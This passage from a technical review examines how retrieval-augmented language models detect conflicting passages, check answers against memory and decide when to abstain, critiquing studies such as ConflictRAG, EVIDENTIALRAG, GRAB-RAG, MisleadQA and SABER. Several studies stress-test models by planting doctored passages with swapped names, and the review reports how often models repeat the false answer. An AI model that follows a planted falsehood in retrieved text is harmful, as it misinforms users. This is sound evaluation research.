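An NLI model learns to detect contradiction from general-purpose training data. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small classifier specifically on pairs of retrieved passages. Their system retrieves five passages, which make ten pairs, and asking a large language model about every pair would be slow and expensive. The classifier therefore checks all the pairs first, and the language model checks only the pairs the classifier is uncertain about.

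The first stage joins the question to each passage and computes an embedding of 384 numbers, e₁ for one passage and e₂ for the other. The classifier's input is a list of 1,536 numbers:

[e₁, e₂, |e₁ − e₂|, e₁ ⊙ e₂]

The third part is the absolute difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, and the fourth is the product of each pair. A small neural network uses the list to estimate the probability that the passages conflict.

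The differences and products compare the documents with each other, which the detector in the health experiment seems not to have done. If one number in each embedding is +1 for yes and −1 for no, the product of the two is −1 exactly when the passages disagree. Cosine similarity also uses these products, but it adds them with equal weight, so a few numbers about stance have little effect among hundreds about topic. The trained network can give the stance numbers more weight. Wang and colleagues used the same embedding model that Baidya used to index passages, so the embeddings probably contain some information about opposition that an average similarity hides.

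If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, the second stage asks GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, to judge the pair. The first stage settled 73% of the pairs alone. On 5,000 pairs, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier only | 89.2% | 120 ms | $0 |
| Both stages | 90.8% | 845 ms | $12.80 |
| Language model only | 95.1% | 2,340 ms | $34.00 |

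The two-stage system saves 62% of the cost, but its accuracy is much closer to the small classifier's than to the language model's, and no better than if it chose pairs for the language model at random. Sending a random 27% of the pairs would give an expected accuracy of 0.73 × 89.2% + 0.27 × 95.1% = 90.8%. The classifier's confidence does not seem to identify the pairs where the language model would help most, perhaps because the classifier is wrong about as often on pairs it is sure of as on the others, or because the uncertain pairs are hard for the language model too. Language models have become much cheaper and more capable since GPT-4o-mini, so having one judge all ten pairs may now be the better choice for many services.

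Wang and colleagues report that their classifier detects contradictions with 92.1% precision and 85.6% recall, giving an F1 (their harmonic mean) of 88.7%. They tested it on NQ-Conflict, a set of 500 examples they made by having GPT-4o insert contradictions into material for ordinary search questions. People who checked 100 of the examples judged that 91% of the insertions had worked as intended. The team describes the set as supplementary because a classifier could still pick up on traces of the rewriting, such as a change in style. Without retraining, the classifier's F1 was 83.4% on AmbigQA, whose ambiguous questions lead to naturally differing passages. That is a better estimate for real searches, and the drop of five points suggests that most of what the classifier learned was not specific to inserted contradictions.

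Precision would be lower for a service where conflicts are rarer. Together with the 90.8% accuracy, the figures imply that about 42% of the test pairs conflicted and that the system wrongly flagged about 5% of the consistent pairs. If only 5% of a service's pairs conflicted, more than half of the flags would be false alarms. A question with ten consistent pairs would have up to a 43% chance of at least one false alarm if the mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because each passage appears in four pairs, but abstaining whenever any pair is flagged would still withhold many good answers.

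ConflictRAG does not use the flag to abstain. For factual disagreements, it ranks the sources by credibility and answers from the most credible one. On NQ-Conflict, 71.4% of its answers were correct, compared with 54.8% without the detector and 58.2% with the detector but without the steps for resolving conflicts. Detection alone therefore added only about three points, and most of the improvement depended on the resolution steps.

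### Evidence for each answer

A pairwise detector indicates whether two passages disagree, but not how much support each answer has overall. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) instead uses a language model to read each passage and assign an amount of evidence, zero or more, to every candidate answer, and treats these amounts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. With two possible answers, it gives a density for every value of p, the probability that the first answer is right. If the evidence is e₁ for the first answer and e₂ for the second, the density is proportional to

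p^e₁ × (1 − p)^e₂

With no evidence, the density is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible. With ten units for each answer, it has a narrow peak at 0.5. In general, for M answers, the expected probability of answer j and the uncertainty u are

p_j = (e_j + 1) / S,  u = M / S,  where S is the total evidence plus M

Evidence of (10, 10) gives S = 22, an expected probability of 11/22 for each answer, and an uncertainty of 2/22, or about 0.09. Evidence of (0, 0) gives S = 2, an expected probability of 1/2 for each answer, and an uncertainty of 1. A model's ordinary confidence would be 0.5 in both cases, but the Dirichlet distribution distinguishes a conflict between well-supported answers from a lack of evidence for either.

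This method requires the amounts of evidence to be on a meaningful scale. A passage with one unit of evidence for one of two answers has an uncertainty of 2/3, while a passage with ten units has an uncertainty of 1/6. In standard evidential learning, a network learns the scale from training data, but here it comes from a prompt to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's evidence scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human rankings on 100 passages. The correlation would be the same if every score were ten times too large, so it does not test whether the scale is right.

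### Combining the passages

The system combines passages using a variant of Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging evidence from several sources. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one passage gives evidence of (10, 0) for them while another gives (0, 10). Each passage then has a belief of 10/12 in the answer it supports and an uncertainty of 2/12. The conflict K is the product of the two opposing beliefs, 10/12 × 10/12, or 0.69. The shared ignorance h is the product of the two uncertainties, 2/12 × 2/12, or 0.03.

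The classical rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which in this example leaves an uncertainty of 1/11, as if the matter were nearly settled. Hossain and colleagues instead move part of the conflict into the uncertainty:

U = h + λK

With the default λ of 0.6, U is 0.44. The system answers directly if U is below 0.35, reports that the sources disagree if U is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if U is higher. Here it would report the disagreement, which seems right.

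However, adding h and K removes the distinction that the Dirichlet distribution was meant to provide. Suppose one passage gives weak evidence of (2.5, 0) and the other is irrelevant. There is no conflict, but U is again 0.44, because the weak passage alone has an uncertainty of 2/4.5. The system would choose the same route and instruct the model to explain that the sources disagree, although only one of them addresses the question. The researchers calculate the average conflict between passages, but use it only as a diagnostic. Using h and K separately to choose the route would preserve the distinction.

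The order of the passages also matters, because the system merges them one at a time. With two passages whose evidence is (10, 0) and one whose evidence is (0, 10), the final U is 0.21 if the (0, 10) passage comes second, and the system answers directly. If that passage comes last, U is 0.49 and the system reports a disagreement. This is in addition to any effect that page order has on the answering model. A rule that combines all the passages at once would avoid the effect of merge order.

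A single misleading passage with evidence of (10, 0) leaves U at 0.17, so the system answers directly. Several copies of the same false claim would reduce U further, because the formula treats every passage as an independent source. Such duplication is a practical concern, since the audit of Tencent's search assistant found that several links often led back to the same source.

### Calibration and refusals

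Hossain and colleagues tested the system using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write the answers. This model is larger than those in the health experiment but much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. They compared the system with three other retrieval systems, the best of which was Corrective RAG, a method that evaluates the quality of retrieved text. Calibration error fell from 0.154 with Corrective RAG to 0.122 with their system. On questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence, the share of responses containing an unsupported or contradicted statement fell from 45.3% to 34.8%, while abstentions rose from 25.1% to 39.2%.

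The paper reports a refusal precision of 72.5%, a recall of 68.3% and an F1 of 71.5%, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 70.3%. Averaging over three runs cannot explain the difference. In each run, F1 is at most the average of precision and recall, so its mean over the runs cannot exceed 70.4%. The figures for the other systems are consistent. The error is small compared with the lead over Corrective RAG, which had an F1 of 51.5%. The measure also counts as a refusal an answer that explains a disagreement, so it does not show how well the system decides when to abstain completely.

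The results for different thresholds are harder to reconcile with a useful uncertainty score:

| Thresholds for explaining and abstaining | Abstentions | Responses with an unsupported or contradicted statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.50 | 48.5% | 38.2% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.50 and 0.80 | 28.4% | 32.1% |

The system made more bad statements as it abstained more often. Their number should have fallen, because a refusal contains few factual claims. The researchers describe the table as showing the expected trade-off and do not explain this pattern. The overall improvement may therefore come more from the summary of competing claims given to the answering model than from the choice of when to abstain. Testing that summary without the thresholds would help show whether this is the case.

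How conflict is calculated seems to matter. With the classical rule, 45.6% of responses contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, about the same as for Corrective RAG. Moving all of the conflict into the uncertainty lowered that share to 35.2%, so the exact value of λ matters less than keeping most of the conflict in the calculation.

### Evidence distributions in training

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses Dirichlet distributions to train the answering model itself. It sorts training questions into four categories by whether the model knows the answer from memory and whether the retrieved text contains it. Training rewards the correct answer if either source has it, and "I don't know" otherwise. Two added output layers, one for the prompt with documents and one for the question alone, each estimate which category a question belongs to and how uncertain that estimate is.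 When the two estimates strongly disagree and the one with documents is fairly certain, the example gets more weight in training.

Compared with an earlier training method, this raised a combined F1 for answering and abstaining from 0.465 to 0.545 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 0.524 to 0.604 for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions. Nearly all of the Qwen model's gain came from better answers, since its F1 for abstention alone rose only from 0.517 to 0.520.

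Shin and colleagues' formula groups the four categories only by whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer. The score therefore compares a guess about this made without the documents with a judgement made after reading them. Shin and colleagues describe disagreement between the two estimates as a conflict between memory and retrieved evidence, but the formula doesn't compare the answer from memory with the answer in the documents. If the model remembers one singer and the documents name another, the score can be low as long as both estimates predict that the documents contain the correct answer.

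## Checking the answer from documents against the answer from memory

When the only page that answers the question is wrong, a system needs something outside the documents to compare it with. The model's answer from memory is the easiest to obtain. Setiawan tested two checks against memory in GRAB-RAG, the benchmark in which "Anne Archer" replaced Tami Lynn as the singer of a song.

### The same questions with four sets of passages

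Setiawan drew 500 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough for an answer. The models were Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to fit on one consumer graphics card. Each model answered the same questions with four sets of five passages:

- Supportive: only passages that support the correct answer, repeated where the collection supplies fewer than five.
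- Degraded: three such passages, plus two that the search ranked highly but that do not contain the answer.
- Missing: five highly ranked passages without the answer.
- Misleading: one doctored passage and four without the answer.

To make a doctored passage, software collects names from the whole collection and sorts them by type, such as person, organization or country. It then finds the correct answer in a supporting passage and replaces every mention with another name of the same type and similar length. One doctored passage attributes Tami Lynn's birth year and birthplace to Anne Archer. If the answer is a year, the software shifts it by 10 to 30 years. It drops any question for which it cannot make a clean swap, leaving 202 questions from Natural Questions and 330 from HotpotQA.

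Setiawan read 200 of the swaps and found that 13% were broken. In one, the Samuel Adams Brewery replaced the Dutch Empire as Indonesia's opponent. Excluding the broken ones from the audited sample barely changed the results.

### Three prompts and two checks

The baseline prompt tells the model to answer from the passages and gives no guidance on abstaining. A second prompt adds an instruction to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information, and a third asks the model to reason step by step about whether they do. The two remaining policies use the second prompt and then check the result against the model's answer from memory. The string check compares that answer with the answer from the passages, and the inference check compares it with the passages themselves.

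These are averages over the three models and two collections. The last two columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly from supportive passages under the abstention instruction, so the first zero follows by definition.

| Policy | Misleading: answered | Supportive: answered | Supportive: known questions refused | Degraded: known questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
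| Abstention instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| String check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Inference check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

With the abstention instruction, the models answered almost none of the same questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, about 63% of the answers they gave repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average share of questions answered with misleading evidence by about four points, but all of that improvement came from Phi. Llama and Qwen answered about as many of these questions as before.

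The average also combines two very different rates. The models answered 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the chain of facts a HotpotQA question depends on, and that the model detects the inconsistency. A simpler explanation is that the evidence is often incomplete as well as false. A HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, and the misleading set includes a doctored version of one and omits the other, so a model can be right to abstain even if it detects no inconsistency. The 63% is therefore the better estimate of what these models do when a false passage seems to answer the whole question.

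### Why a sufficiency check misses a false passage

A doctored passage counts as sufficient because it still supplies a plausible answer, just as a mistaken cholesterol page meets Joren's definition. Someone who has only the question and the passages, and does not know who sang the song, has as much reason to call the doctored version sufficient as the original. Reasoning more carefully about sufficiency does not change this, which is consistent with the small effect of the step-by-step prompt.

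The same limit should apply to much better sufficiency detectors. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, describe RINSE, which scores the passages before the model answers. It adds up three measures with equal weights:

- how well the passages cover each part of the question's wording;
- how strongly a small question-answering model prefers the best candidate answer in any passage to the option that there is none;
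- how far the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after it has read the question and up to five passages together, points in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in training.

Chen and colleagues compared sufficient and insufficient versions of the same examples from six datasets. With ties counted as half a success, RINSE gave the sufficient version the higher score 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Luna, which gave only yes/no verdicts and so tied on at least 26% of the pairs in every dataset. It put at most 9% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 16% for RINSE. RINSE needs only 36.5 milliseconds per question.

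In all of these tests, the insufficient version lacked a needed fact or came with a question that the passages did not answer. None contained a planted false answer, so RINSE's response to the Anne Archer passage can only be inferred. The swap does not affect how well the passages cover the question's wording, and it leaves a name for the question-answering model to find. The third measure might change if the 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned about the singer, but that model was trained only to distinguish complete evidence from incomplete evidence. RINSE would therefore probably score the doctored passage about as highly as the original. Chen and colleagues deliberately made the score independent of the answering model's memory. That is sensible for finding gaps, but with a single false passage, memory may be the only clue. Running RINSE on Setiawan's four sets of passages would test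 this.

Chen and colleagues' results also qualify the finding that small models abstain when evidence is missing. They told twelve open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Many of the insufficient document sets lack only one needed passage, whereas Setiawan removed every supporting passage, so small models may notice only the more obvious gaps. Putting RINSE in front of the twelve models lowered the share of questions with insufficient evidence that they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the share with sufficient evidence that they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

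False passages also mislead somewhat larger models. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that included "insufficient information" as an option. The models answered a little under half of the questions correctly from memory. After reading one false passage, they switched to its answer in 75.4% of these cases. They kept the correct answer in about 18%, which leaves less than 7% for abstentions and other wrong answers together. Larger size did not help within the Qwen3 family, where Qwen3-32B switched more often than Qwen3-8B (85.4% against 63.7%).

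When the prompt told the models to use only passages that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain, they still chose the false answer 69.4% of the time. This was consistent with the prompt, which also told them not to correct the passages from their own knowledge. In all of these cases, the model had given the correct answer from memory, so comparing the two answers would have revealed the conflict. The study did not test larger commercial models or models that reason before answering.

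### Comparing the two answers

Setiawan's string check asks the model the question a second time, without passages. If the model abstains or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the first result. Otherwise, it measures the word overlap between the two answers using token F1, the harmonic mean of the share of words in the first answer that also appear in the second and the share of words in the second that also appear in the first. The system keeps the answer from the passages if the F1 is at least 0.8 and abstains otherwise.

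If the model's answer from memory is "Tami Lynn" and its answer from the passage is "Anne Archer", the F1 between them is 0 and the system abstains. But "Lynn" and "Tami Lynn" have an F1 of only 0.67, so the system also abstains when the two answers name the same person in different ways.

The check reduced the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%. However, when the passages were supportive, it refused 49.8% of the questions that the model had previously got right. Differences in wording explain only a small part of these refusals. With the F1 threshold lowered to 0.2, so that a small overlap was enough, the check still refused 40.4% of those questions. Most of the refusals therefore occurred because the remembered answer differed in substance from the answer based on the documents.

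The models' memory was poor on these questions. Without passages, they answered only 12% of the questions in the misleading set correctly, and no model scored above 32.7% on any collection. Yet when they answered from memory, they reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100. The cut-off of 50 therefore excluded very few answers, and moving it between 0 and 80 changed the results by no more than 0.3 points.

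The string check withheld 68% of the answers that the models would have given to misleading questions. Withholding 68% of answers at random would leave 25% of the supportive questions answered, while the check left 33% answered. The check kept about half of the answers known to be right, compared with about a third under random withholding. For Qwen on Natural Questions, it withheld about 80% of the answers in both conditions. Much of the check's apparent safety therefore came from refusing more often in general.

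The check does nothing when the model has no remembered answer. Phi abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions when answering from memory, and the string check reduced the share of misleading HotpotQA questions it answered only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

### Comparing the passages with the remembered answer

The inference check uses the same rule for ignoring a weak memory. If there is a confident remembered answer, a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares each passage with the statement that this answer is correct. The system abstains if any passage contradicts the statement. Otherwise it keeps the answer from the passages.

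With the inference check, the model answered 14.0% of the misleading questions, about as few as with the string check, but refused only 31.0% of the supportive questions that it had got right. It answered 55% of the supportive questions, whereas random refusal at the same rate would leave 27% answered.

Much of this advantage disappears when some passages are irrelevant, as they usually are in a real search. With the degraded set, the inference check rejected 51.4% of the model's correct answers, compared with 55.7% for the string check.

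For Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan investigated the refusals by giving the inference check the correct answer instead of the remembered one. With supportive passages, refusals fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, so nearly all of them had come from errors in the remembered answers. With degraded passages, they fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%. The statement being checked was now true and the supporting passages were still there, so the inference model was probably finding contradictions in the two irrelevant passages. Setiawan offers the same explanation but did not inspect those passages.

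If so, the check may have done well on misleading questions partly because each set of passages includes four irrelevant ones. If two irrelevant passages cause a refusal in 58% of cases, four would cause one in roughly 80%, assuming they act independently, even without the doctored passage. The check withheld 90% of Llama's answers to the misleading Natural Questions. Running it on the doctored passage alone would show how much of this came from recognizing the false name.

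### When memory shares the error

Both checks fail if the model remembers the same wrong answer that the passage gives. Setiawan uses this to explain why none of the 15 answers that Llama gave to misleading Natural Questions after the inference check were correct. Another reason is that the check withholds correct answers that the passage contradicts, such as Tami Lynn when the model ignores the passage and answers from memory.

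Shared errors should be rare in GRAB-RAG, because the planted names are close to random and a model is unlikely to have learned the same one in training. They are probably more common on the open web, since a popular misconception can appear in both the retrieved pages and the training data. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the six small models were wrong from memory on 17.6% of the health questions, and on those an incorrect page always gave the same wrong answer.

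Their averages allow a rough estimate of how a comparison with memory would perform there, assuming that a page never moves a model away from the answer the page supports. With only the incorrect page, the system would withhold the 40% of answers that the page had changed, answer the other 60%, and be right on 71% of those. Han and colleagues' conflict-aware score reached 60.8% at about half coverage and needed a trained detector.

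When the models are given only the correct page, the same rule would withhold the 9% of answers that retrieval had corrected. Accuracy on the remaining questions would be 91%, slightly lower than the 92% the models achieve with no check. For yes/no questions, the system releases only answers the model also gave from memory, so retrieval can confirm an answer but never correct it.

If one page in ten were incorrect, the rule would raise accuracy from 86.7% to 89.4% and refuse 12% of the questions. About two thirds of the withheld answers would have been right. A service might accept that for questions about medicines, but it would defeat the purpose of retrieval for recent events, where the model's memory is often out of date.

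### Why the ranking did not improve

Setiawan also measured how well each policy's confidence ranked its decisions, using the average error rate over all coverage levels, where lower is better. The abstention instruction scored 0.434, the string check 0.451 and the inference check 0.452.

This is partly a result of how the checks assign confidence. An answer that passes keeps its confidence, so the remaining answers stay in the same order. An answer that fails becomes an abstention with a confidence of zero. The measure counts abstaining on a misleading question as correct, so these correct abstentions rank at the bottom. Agreement with memory may still be useful for ranking. A fairer test would use a graded score, such as the probability that a passage contradicts the remembered answer, to lower confidence without turning every answer that fails into an abstention.

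### Abstaining when both sources are confident

Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, tested a rule that uses the model's confidence in its remembered answer, not the content of that answer. They recorded their criteria for success before running the experiments, which makes a failure harder to explain away.

The system measured confidence in the answer from memory as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.71, the cube root of their product. For the answer based on retrieval, the system measured how similar the answer's embedding was to that of the retrieved text. It converted both measures to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, then subtracted a penalty from the memory rank that was the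 same for every question in a collection. It gave the answer with the higher rank after the penalty. It abstained if that rank was below 0.3, or if both ranks were above 0.7 before the penalty and within 0.15 of each other after it.

Lee and colleagues call this second case a conflict, but the rule never compares the two answers, so it would abstain even if both were the same singer.

The second case was also rare, leading to ten abstentions among 1,196 questions on scientific documents and none among 1,759 on encyclopedia articles. For the encyclopedia articles, the penalty was set to 0.488, so the memory score could not exceed 0.512. The retrieval score had to be above 0.7, which left a gap of at least 0.188, so the rule could never apply. For the scientific documents, the penalty was set to 0.328. If the two ranks were unrelated, the conditions would hold for about nine questions by chance,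 close to the ten observed. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether abstaining is useful when two confident answers compete.

The system as a whole passed two of its four criteria. On questions about scientific documents, the answers it gave were more accurate than the ones it withheld (72.5% against 51.1%), so it abstained on harder questions. But always answering from retrieval, without abstaining, was right on 80.6% of all the questions. The system answered only 80.9% of them and still gave more wrong answers, because it sometimes chose the answer from memory over a better one from retrieval.

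No rule for choosing between the two answers could have improved accuracy much here. Lee and colleagues generated the questions from the passages that contain the answers, which strongly favours retrieval. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the answer from memory was correct on only 6% to 8% of the questions. It was correct when the retrieved answer was wrong on only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions. Of the 3% of Llama's answers from memory with the highest confidence, 42% were correct, compared with 81% for retrieval on the same questions.

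The other negative result came when Lee and colleagues used a score to pick 32 questions for further fine-tuning. The score favored questions where the model had low confidence in its remembered answer, the retrieved answer differed from the remembered one, and the retrieved answer closely matched its source. To succeed, training on these questions had to produce a better model than both no further training and training on 32 random questions. It failed for all four models. After the researchers corrected a formatting error in the Llama prompts, the selected questions beat random ones for that model, but the improvement over no further training was still too uncertain to pass.

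They then removed confidence from the selection score for three of the models. This caused no detectable loss for any of them, and for Gemma-2-9B the selection now met both criteria. However, each run included only three training steps, and the differences between models were small.

Lee and colleagues recommend measuring how often each source is right when the other is wrong before building a system to choose between them. In their own data, the answer from memory could correct the answer from documents on less than 0.5% of the questions. When the small health models read an incorrect page, it could do so on about 40%. A service that receives both kinds of question would need to estimate how far to trust each answer on each question. Other researchers have tried to learn this from the model's hidden states.

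## Estimating from hidden states which answer to trust

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, for every token. These lists are its hidden states. The model calculates its output probabilities from the last layer, so earlier layers can hold information that doesn't show in the output. Huang and colleagues' linear classifier for confident errors is a probe, which is a classifier that takes hidden states as input.

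*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a system that uses two probes. One estimates whether the model's answer from memory is correct, and the other estimates whether its answer from the documents is correct.

### From one question to two estimates

The language model first gives two short answers, one from the question alone and one with the retrieved document. SABER then works in four steps:

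1. The model reads the question with no instruction, and the system stores its hidden state at one chosen layer. This is meant to capture how well the model knows the subject.
2. The model writes out its reasoning six times, three times from memory and three times from the document. One prompt tells it to assume that its own knowledge is correct, and the other tells it to assume that the document is.
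3. The model re-reads each piece of reasoning under an instruction to judge, from its own knowledge, whether the reasoning is reliable. The system ignores any verdict and averages the hidden states over the words of the reasoning.
4. The system averages the three results for memory and the three for the document, adds the state from the first step, and passes everything to two small neural networks. Each outputs the probability that one of the two answers is correct.

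The re-reading prompt leaves out the document, so the model can check document-based reasoning only against what it learned in training. The step therefore resembles Setiawan's checks against memory, but gives a graded result. It is also less of a self-assessment than it seems, because the question about whether the reasoning is reliable comes after the reasoning. The models process text from left to right, so the hidden states that SABER uses cannot depend on that question, although the instruction at the top of the prompt can affect them.

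### Four outcomes

SABER compares each probability with a threshold, normally 0.5, which gives four possible outcomes. The examples and probabilities below are invented.

| Outcome | Question | Answer from memory | Answer from the document | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust memory | Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley (0.93) | Percy Shelley (0.12) | Mary Shelley |
| Trust the document | Who is the mayor of a certain town? | The previous mayor (0.20) | The mayor elected last month (0.88) | The new mayor |
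| Trust either | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (0.96) | Canberra (0.98) | Canberra |
| Abstain | When did a village's ferry service start? | 1921 (0.15) | 1934, from a page about another village (0.25) | "I don't know" |

A single score for conflict with memory would be high for the first, second and fourth questions, so a system that abstained on conflict would answer none of them. SABER answers two of them, because it can fall back on memory when only the document is bad and abstains only when both answers look wrong. It can also abstain when both answers make the same mistake. On yes/no questions, a perfect version would abstain only in that case, since two opposite answers cannot both be wrong.

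SABER's four outcomes reduce to picking the answer with the higher probability and abstaining if that probability is below the threshold. SABER doesn't require the two probabilities to be consistent. If "yes" gets 0.7 and "no" gets 0.6, at least one must be too high, but the system treats either answer as trustworthy.

### Accuracy when the system has to answer

Zhu and colleagues pooled five datasets built to study conflict with memory into about 69,000 question-document pairs. They ran four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on every pair and recorded whether each model's answer from memory and its answer from the document were correct. Weighted by dataset size, their figures for Llama-3.1-8B show that both answers were wrong for about 40% of the pairs, only the document-based answer was right for 36%, both were right for 15%, and only the memory-based answer was right for 9%.

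This design avoids two problems with Han and colleagues' detector. It uses the same predictors for good and bad documents, without indicating which is which, and keeps all pairs that share a question in the same data split. The training set had about 55,000 pairs.

The table compares SABER's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B with that of two fixed policies and CR-DPO, an earlier method that fine-tunes the language model on better and worse responses to conflicts. SABER always answers in this comparison.

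| Dataset | Always memory | Always the document | CR-DPO | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 31.2% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 58.4% |
| ConflictQA | 22.7% | 46.8% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| ConflictBank | 23.5% | 69.4% | 52.3% | 80.2% |
| TriviaQA | 80.8% | 57.1% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| Natural Questions | 41.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, SABER was more accurate than any of the eight methods that leave the language model unchanged. The exception was ConFiQA with Qwen-2.5-7B, where a prompt warning that the document might be untrustworthy reached 59.5% accuracy and SABER reached 57.0%.

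CR-DPO did better than SABER in three of the 20 combinations. It led by only 0.3 points on ConflictQA with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.3 points on TriviaQA with Qwen-2.5-7B. The third lead was nine points on Natural Questions, but that test set has only 242 questions, so the difference is 22 questions. Another run of SABER with the same training data scored 54.5%. CR-DPO may well be better there, but by how much is uncertain. With both 3-billion-parameter models, SABER was ahead on all five datasets.

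On questions where only Llama-3.1-8B's memory was right, SABER answered correctly 65% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, while always following the document was correct at most 17.5% of the time. This adds little to overall accuracy where such questions are rare. On ConFiQA, where they make up about 6% of questions, SABER's overall gain over always following the document was 1.4 points.

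### Coverage, risk and cost

To test abstention, Zhu and colleagues told the model in the competing prompts that it could reply "I don't know". The strongest of these prompts warns about untrustworthy documents, and its results are in brackets below. Risk is the error rate among the answers given, or 100% minus selective accuracy. Abstention F1 measures how well the abstentions match the questions where both answers were wrong.

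| Model | Coverage | Risk | Abstention F1 | F1 from always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% (59.8%) | 16.2% (28.8%) | 72.5 (56.2) | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.5% (81.6%) | 12.9% (38.5%) | 78.0 (39.8) | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.6% (70.7%) | 17.2% (41.9%) | 76.8 (51.0) | 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.0% (73.0%) | 17.0% (44.8%) | 76.6 (42.0) | 63 |

The last column is calculated from the share of questions where both answers were wrong. That share is so large (40% to 46%) that a system refusing every question would get a higher F1 than the prompt. SABER's F1 is 14 to 20 points higher than such a system's, and this margin is a better guide to its skill than its lead over the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures imply that about three quarters of SABER's abstentions were on questions where both answers were wrong, and the rest were on questions where at least one was correct.

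At the same coverage as the prompt, SABER reduced risk by 19% to 53%, depending on the model, so its lower risk is not just a result of answering fewer questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 lowered coverage from 84% to 41% and risk from 27% to 8%.

However, the abstention test omits two useful comparisons. One is R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" and appears only in the accuracy results. The other is a plain confidence threshold. The researchers test a method that picks whichever answer has the higher token probability, but they don't let it abstain when both probabilities are low. So it is unclear how much of the improvement requires hidden states.

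Training takes little compute. The predictors for all four models took less than 0.6 GPU-hours, plus about 15 to extract the hidden states, compared with about 72 for CR-DPO and 13 for R-Tuning. The compute needed per question is probably the bigger obstacle, but Zhu and colleagues do not report it. SABER needs 15 runs of the model per question, while ordinary retrieval needs one. These runs produce two short answers, six pieces of reasoning of up to 256 tokens each, six re-readings and one reading of the question alone. Using one piece of reasoning per source would reduce the total to seven runs and lower the researchers' balanced score by at most 3.2 points. This score averages accuracy on the questions where only memory is right and those where only the document is.

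### Reliability or the habits of the datasets

A predictor could score higher on the pooled test set by recognizing which dataset a question comes from. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 72% of the TriviaQA questions from memory but only 15% of those in one part of ConFiQA, so the dataset alone helps predict whether the answer from memory is correct. The documents also have distinctive styles. ConflictBank's, for instance, are long synthetic texts that follow a template.

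Zhu and colleagues tested for this by leaving out one dataset at a time, counting the three parts of ConFiQA separately. They trained SABER on the other six and tested it on the missing one. ConflictBank had the largest loss of accuracy:

| Model | ConflictBank in training | ConflictBank left out | Always the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 54.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.7% | 52.3% | 66.5% |
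| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.5% | 59.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 72.3% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

When ConflictBank was left out of training, all four models would have done better by always following the document. Across seven datasets and four models, SABER beat the better of the two fixed policies in all 28 cases when the dataset was in training, but in only 18 when it was left out. Outside TriviaQA, none of those 18 wins exceeded 4.5 points.

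Accuracy changed little on most of the datasets, and Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the transfer as robust. But for most of those datasets, the training data still included a very similar one. When one part of ConFiQA was left out, the other two parts remained, and all three were produced by the same method. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions documents also share a method of construction. ConflictBank and ConflictQA, the two datasets with the most distinctive formats, lost the most on the balanced score, at 19 to 34 points.

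Some of what the predictors learn carries over to new datasets. SABER scored 56 to 73 on these two datasets without training on them, while a fixed policy gets about 50 on the same balanced score. The predictors probably learn a mixture of reliability and patterns specific to the training datasets, with those patterns accounting for much of the advantage. The researchers report no coverage, risk or abstention F1 for the datasets left out of training, so it is unknown whether SABER abstains on the right questions in a new domain. None of the tests used ordinary search results.

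### Probes that detect conflict

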